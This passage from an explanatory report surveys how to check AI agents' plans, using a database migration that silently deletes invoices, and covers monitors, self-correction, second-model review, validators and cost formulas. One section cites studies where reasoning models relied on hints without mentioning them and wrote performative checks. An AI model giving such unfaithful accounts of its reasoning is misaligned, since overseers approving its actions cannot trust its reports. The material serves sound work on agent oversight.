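There is much less evidence for unfamiliar work. Huang and colleagues state that performance on unseen tasks and agents "remains unmeasured". They split the runs from each set of tasks at random or nearly so, so the monitor was probably judging new attempts at tasks already in its training data. The monitor also learns from final verdicts. If the firm had recorded earlier migrations as successes before anyone noticed the missing refunds, the monitor would have learned to rate migrations of this kind as safe.

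*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on new tasks. The monitor checks for invalid actions, repetition without progress, and reasoning that doesn't match what the agent has observed. When it finds either of the last two, it gives the agent advice based on earlier recoveries from similar trouble. Its first lessons came from 50 tasks, and the researchers scored it on 50 others. In a simulated shop, the agent's average score was 0.50 with the monitor and 0.19 without it.

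The researchers also copied 200 runs just before the monitor stepped in, and let one copy of each continue without its advice. The agent got out of its immediate difficulty in 61 per cent of the runs with advice and 34 per cent of those without. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and the same in 101.

The tasks were new, but the shop and its rules stayed the same. The study also shows how a monitor with a fixed rule can fail. One monitor flagged a problem whenever an action left the page unchanged. In one task, this correctly stopped an endless search. In another, the agent was choosing a product's options, which doesn't change the page. The monitor flagged a problem anyway, and the agent left the page and lost its choices. A monitor can wrongly treat a new situation as a familiar one, just as an expert can. When Ji and colleagues made their own program step in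 without first checking whether help was needed, the agent did worse than it did alone.

Neither monitor would be likely to stop the agent from deleting the invoices, because the agent isn't repeating itself, its command is valid, and the run looks like many that ended well. A written rule could stop it. Huang and colleagues added five rules from a shop's policies to their monitor and found that 21 of 265 successful runs had broken at least one. In one of the shop's tasks, a customer wanted to exchange one item and return another. Processing the return first changed the status of the whole order, which blocked the exchange. One agent discovered this too late, while another made the exchange first and succeeded. A rule about order status would cover this case exactly, but someone has to know about the problem to write the rule.

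### When "delete" also removes the invoices

The agent could discover the danger in this firm by reading the database's structure, which records that deleting a customer deletes the linked invoices, and the in-house command's code, which shows that it empties a table record by record. But each fact looks harmless alone, and an agent that expects "delete" to have its usual meaning has little reason to connect them. Running the command on a disposable copy lets the agent notice their combined effect, provided that it has first written down what should happen.

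Suppose the agent makes the copy after step 3, when the billing program already uses the new table but the existing invoices are still linked to the old one. It writes four expectancies and then runs the command:

| Written before the trial | Result on the copy |
|---|---|
| The command finishes without an error. | It does. |
| The old table no longer exists. | It is gone. |
| The new table still holds 40,000 records. | It does. |
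| No other table loses a record. | The invoice table falls from 310,000 records to none. |

Most planners would write the first three, because they describe what the command is for. All three would come true even as the firm lost its invoices. The problem shows up only in the fourth, which concerns what the command should leave alone.

The trial also works when nobody has thought of invoices, because the harness can count the records in every table before and after, so the agent doesn't have to guess which table matters. This is a large advantage over a table of states, which can only show faults in the columns the planner chose. Counting won't reveal records whose contents have changed, but the harness can compare contents too, since nobody else is using the copy.

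Writing the expectancy first matters because an agent can easily explain the result afterwards. If it sees an empty invoice table, it might decide that the copy never included the invoices, but the count it recorded earlier rules that out. To test any other explanation, the agent could restore the copy, confirm that it holds 310,000 invoices, and rerun only the delete command.

The agent can then link the existing invoices to the new table and repeat the whole trial on a fresh copy. The copy must have the same settings as the real database and include all its tables. If the agent copies only the two customer tables to save time, the copy will contain no invoices, so the trial can't show whether any would be lost, and all four expectancies will come true.

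## Choosing who checks, and measuring whether the check helps

An agent that leaves the invoice table out of its disposable copy is unlikely to find that mistake by reviewing its own trial, because it didn't see that the table was needed. Another checker might notice. A firm can assign the check to the same model, another model, a validator or a person. Each takes time or money, and a false alarm from any of them can make a sound plan worse.

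### Self-correction in 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) argued for letting a model check itself. The model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments, repeating the last two steps up to four times. On seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by about 20 percentage points on average. Gains were especially large on tasks such as dialogue, where people or GPT-4 judged which version was better. Later experiments, including the one in the simulated kitchen, used this method as a standard comparison.

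In mathematics, no model improved by more than 0.2 points when it checked its own work. For 94 per cent of its solutions, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong, so the models could repair some mistakes that they couldn't find on their own.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that a review could also do harm. They asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again:

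| Correct answers | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews stop once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows why some earlier studies had found large gains. Those studies used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a model never revised a right answer. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On the multiple-choice common-sense questions, the wrong options often looked relevant, and a request for review may have pushed the model towards one of them.

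Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. In one, several copies of a model debated their answers. After nine responses, the debate got 83.0 per cent of the mathematics questions right, but taking the most common of nine separate answers got 88.2 per cent. The other came from a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write text covering a long list of concepts, and the review prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When the researchers put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent in one call, and reviewing the result lowered the score to 75.1. A designer with a good list of hazards should therefore try putting it in the planning prompt before adding a separate review.

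### What newer models can correct

Newer models correct themselves better, mainly when they have something definite to test an answer against. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers on several kinds of task. Reviewing improved the models' combined results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT, a type of logic puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check by substituting the proposed answer into the formula.

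| Share of all questions | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

In the third row, Haiku's total fell by only half a point even though the review turned more than a third of its right answers into wrong ones, so the total alone understates the review's effect. In a word game, Haiku changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns and scored worse, so a checker that revises nearly everything probably needs a different prompt. The study didn't compare reviews with other uses of the same effort, so some of the gains may come from having a second try.

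The most favourable evidence for self-checking in planning comes from Google DeepMind. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. The model wrote a plan, judged it, and tried again if it found a fault, up to ten times. When it judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict, its success rate rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent. A perfect judge would have raised it to 91.5 per cent.

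The critic received the rules of the puzzle and had to look up each action's preconditions, test whether they held, and write down the resulting state. On a harder set of puzzles, this procedure raised success from about 56 to 79.5 per cent, while a general request to verify the plan raised it only to 57.5 per cent. Most of the critic's remaining errors were bad plans that it passed, and it rarely rejected a good one. The models date from October 2024, but a current designer can still copy the procedure. Supplying the rules for a firm's own systems is harder.

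Recent reasoning models also check their answers without being asked, though this rarely changes the result. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90 per cent of these passages only confirmed the answer, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. The passages took up 17 to 48 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. A good check should confirm a right answer, so the 90 per cent figure isn't by itself evidence of poor checking. It is more worrying that the models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

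In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) measured how much more an agent can fix when it is told which requirements it has missed. Their agents had to plan shopping and travel under many constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary agent completed 50.8 per cent of the shopping tasks, and an agent that judged and repaired its own work completed 55.8 per cent. When the test's rule-based program listed the unmet requirements, without explaining how to meet them, the agent completed 98.3 per cent. The same rules decided the final score, so this is an upper limit that no firm should expect to reach. But it shows that the agent could nearly always repair a fault in the shopping tasks once something else had found it. The gap was much smaller on questions that required web research, where agents usually failed because they had never found the evidence.

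### Planning agents and formal rules

A validator can find this kind of fault if the rules are written in a form that a program can read. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) used one to measure how often agents break rules they have been told. Its 50 tasks, written in plain English, included parcel deliveries, hospital bed assignments and the distribution of work among servers. A hidden formal version of each task determined which actions were possible at every point. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

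Some systems had to write a whole plan before the validator tested it. Others acted one step at a time and could look up the current state whenever they liked, but an impossible action ended the run. The table averages four models:

| Method | Solvable tasks completed | Tokens per task, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, plain request | 35% | 1.5 |
| Whole plan, reasoning written out first | 48% | 4.3 |
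| Whole plan, Self-Refine | 34% | 7.1 |
| Whole plan, search through partial plans | 28% | 32.3 |
| One step at a time | 23% | 25.6 |
| One step at a time, with a critic | 19% | 45.1 |

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and providers charge by the token. The two most expensive methods used 20 to 30 times as many tokens as a plain request and completed fewer tasks on average. Writing out the reasoning first may have helped, but with only 40 solvable tasks, the improvement could be due to chance.

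Depending on the method, between 46 and 64 per cent of the whole plans contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Agents working one step at a time could have avoided many such errors by checking the current state, but they did so before only 7 per cent of their actions. In 360 attempts at impossible tasks, systems recognised that the task was impossible 32 times (8.9 per cent), and they wrongly called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. For the migration, this suggests that an agent is much more likely to go ahead with a bad plan than to report that no safe plan exists.

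The critic was a separate call to the same model, with the same history as the agent and no tools of its own. Impossible actions ended 66 per cent of the runs with a critic and 67 per cent of those without one. The critic's objections used up the agent's limited steps, so 15 per cent of runs with a critic ran out of steps, compared with under 1 per cent of runs without one.

The researchers deliberately chose four older models without built-in reasoning, and current models would probably do better. Their version of Self-Refine could look only for mechanical faults such as unknown names, so its poor result doesn't contradict the DeepMind study. They mainly recommend placing a validator between the agent and its environment to block actions whose preconditions don't hold, and this advice holds regardless of the model.

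They left open whether agents would recover after such a block. The kitchen experiment suggests that agents would recover but might also cause more latent failures. A firm that installs a validator therefore also needs a check for harm that breaks no written rule.

### A second model

A second model may notice what the first missed, particularly if a different company trained it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 37 open models on nine sets of questions. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer.

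Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from an unrelated model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. One likely reason is that a strong model has already checked its work while solving the problem, so checking again adds little. The questions had definite answers, and checking them required no facts about a particular firm.

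*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7 per cent. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

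The exact figures may be unreliable. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's raw output, and 56.7 per cent was the highest result from several possible pairings, the lowest of which gave 44.7. False alarms are also a concern, since roughly 70 per cent of what Claude and GPT-5.4 reported matched no planted error, although some of those reports may have described real faults that nobody had planted. Reviewers from other companies sometimes reported that a tool didn't exist because they had no information about it.

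Song describes an earlier trial in which later reviewers could see the conclusions of earlier ones, and merely agreed with them. For the migration, the second model should therefore do its own search for programs that use the old table before it sees the agent's list. It also needs access to the scheduled jobs, because the two models can't discover the refund program through discussion if neither has seen it.

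### A person from outside

Auditors and peer reviewers are useful partly because they didn't produce the work. Some evidence suggests that outsiders see a plan differently, but less evidence suggests that they see it more accurately. In experiments on the planning fallacy, people were too optimistic about when they would finish their own work and too pessimistic about when someone else would finish. An outsider can therefore correct a planner's optimism but overestimate how long the work will take.

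The supervisor who suggested closing the backup valve at Three Mile Island had just arrived and had not spent the morning finding explanations for the hot pipe. But this is one recollection of one accident, and by then there were also more signs that something was wrong.

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. The role gives that person permission to criticise, much as a premortem does for a whole team, but it doesn't give them any knowledge. In the army brigade's exercise, the person who objected to the ambush in the wood was useful because they knew about artillery. These cases support asking someone who knows things the planner doesn't, more than they support asking someone to disagree. They don't show that an outside critic finds more problems than a planner who spends the same time criticising.

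In the migration, that person is the finance clerk. The firm could divide the checking like this:

| Checker | Job | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Test each step's preconditions against the database's structure and the agent's log. | A program the agent never looked for |
| Another model | Search separately for anything that uses the old table. | Systems that neither model can open |
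| A validator | Compare the two tables, and block step 4 while any scheduled job names the old one. | Harm that no rule describes |
| A person | List the payments that depend on customer records, and approve step 4. | Small errors among 40,000 records |

The person appears only where the firm needs knowledge or permission. Someone who has to approve every command may soon stop reading them.

### Whether to believe a written check

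The person approving step 4 will probably read a summary such as "I searched for other programs and found none, so the deletion is safe." This summary can mislead if the search never happened, or if it happened but didn't affect the verdict.

Researchers study the second problem by changing what a model reads and checking whether its reasoning mentions the change. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models relied on a hint in the question but mentioned the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. An agent could likewise approve a plan because the instructions implied that it was safe, then write a technical justification that leaves this out.

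Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each written step of reasoning affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked the model to answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in the original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, because a step may seem unnecessary just because other steps contain the same information. The step's score is the average of the two changes.

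More than 30 per cent of the steps that the large open model Kimi-K2.6 wrote for mathematics problems had a score of 0.005 or lower, which means that confidence moved by at most half a percentage point. Some of these steps were checks. In one example, a model wrote a correct check but ignored it, and gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers that came before the check.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the model never changed the answer it was leaning towards in any of 1,704 steps that looked like checking, across 314 answers. But the researchers had already classified these steps as made up for show, so the figure doesn't describe checks in general. A real check would also leave the answer unchanged if it was already correct.

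*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. An agent probably needs written reasoning to compare dozens of scheduled jobs with a list of tables, but it may not need any to decide that a familiar delete command looks fine.

A designer can test this on a disposable copy by adding a scheduled job that reads the old table, then running the check again. If the check still approves the deletion, its verdict doesn't depend on the search it describes. In normal use, the harness can attach the search commands and their results to the summary, so the person approving step 4 doesn't have to trust the agent's account of them.

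### How to measure a check

A trial should show whether a check helps because of its content or only because it adds text and effort. One group of runs can use the real check, a second can get text of the same length that is unrelated to the plan, and a third can have no check. Chen and Chen used this kind of filler text when they tested predictions about single actions.

*Self-Refine* contains a rougher version of this test. On a task about making programs faster, ChatGPT's initial success rate was 23.9 per cent. The rate rose to 24.8 per cent when it rewrote its answers without comments, 26.0 with general comments such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and 27.5 with specific comments. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require the model to identify a particular fault.

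Filler text controls for length but not for effort, since a model can skim it. A fourth group could therefore use the same amount of computation as the check to draft more plans and choose between them. This control matters because debating looked useful until voting was given the same number of responses.

The tester then has to record what happened to good plans as well as bad ones. Haiku's check spoiled nearly as many plans as it repaired, and a single success rate can hide this. The tester can find out which rejections were mistakes by running every original plan, including those the check rejected, on a disposable copy.

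Those runs have to continue long enough for latent failures to appear. If a tester ends the run when the migration finishes, a plan that will later break the refunds counts as a success, and a check that correctly rejected it counts as a false alarm. The worse check would then score higher. The tester should instead move the copy's clock to the end of the month and run every scheduled job.

### When a check is worth its cost

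The following numbers are invented. A firm has 100 migration plans, of which 30 would fail. A check sorts them like this:

| | Would fail | Would work |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 14 |
| Passed | 10 | 56 |

Of the 66 plans that pass, 56 work, or about 85 per cent. Before the check, 70 per cent of all plans worked, so the verifier gain is about 15 points. Whether that gain is worth having depends on how much staff time the check uses. Suppose each check takes 1 hour and each needless revision of a good plan takes 5.

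If a failure takes 50 hours to repair, catching 20 failures in 100 plans saves an average of 10 hours per plan. The check takes 1 hour per plan, and needless revisions add an average of 0.7 hours, because 14 plans in 100 are revised needlessly at 5 hours each. Checking therefore saves the firm a net 8.3 hours per plan. If a failure takes only 3 hours to repair, the check saves 0.6 hours per plan but still takes 1.7, so the firm should skip it and repair failures as they occur.

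In general, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*

where:

- *p* is the share of plans that would fail (0.3 here).
- *d* is the share of failing plans that the check flags (20 of 30).
- *L* is the cost of a failure.
- *c* is the cost of the check.
- *f* is the share of good plans that the check flags (14 of 70).
- *r* is the cost of a needless revision.

With these numbers, the check saves time overall if a failure wastes more than 8.5 hours. If a person checked equally well but took 5 hours per plan, a failure would have to waste more than 28.5 hours. A check doesn't need to be very accurate to be worthwhile. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) similarly proves that, in a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, self-checking helps as long as both kinds of error stay within certain limits.

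The detection rate is uncertain. A check that catches 20 of 30 failures could have a true detection rate anywhere from about half to four fifths, so a firm should see whether its decision would change at either end of that range.

The inequality also assumes that the firm repairs every flagged failure at no extra cost, and that a needlessly revised plan still works. Both assumptions are generous. Repairs take time, and *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models struggle to make full use of feedback even when it comes from outside. Let *s* be the share of flagged failures that a revision repairs, and *h* the share of flagged good plans that it spoils. If every revision costs *r*, checking pays when

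[*p* × *d* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*] × *L* > *c* + [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *r*

Suppose a failure loses the firm 50 hours, and revision repairs half of the flagged failures but spoils a tenth of the flagged good plans. The firm now gains 4.3 hours per plan and spends 2.7, so checking is still worthwhile. If revision repairs only a quarter of the flagged failures, the gain falls to 1.8 hours and checking is no longer worthwhile. When revisions spoil at least as many plans as they repair, the first bracket is zero or less, and the check isn't justified however many hours a failure loses. The firm could still use the check to stop plans and hand them to a person, instead of letting the agent revise them.

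A single figure for the time lost to a failure can also be misleading. Under the simpler assumptions, suppose that 18 of the 30 failures produce an error message and lose 3 hours each, while the other 12 are latent and lose 50 hours each. One check catches all 18 failures with error messages and 2 latent ones. It saves 1.54 hours per plan, which is less than the 1.7 hours it uses. Another check catches 10 of each kind and saves 5.3 hours per plan. Both catch 20 of the 30 failures and raise the same number of false alarms, but only the second saves more time than it uses.
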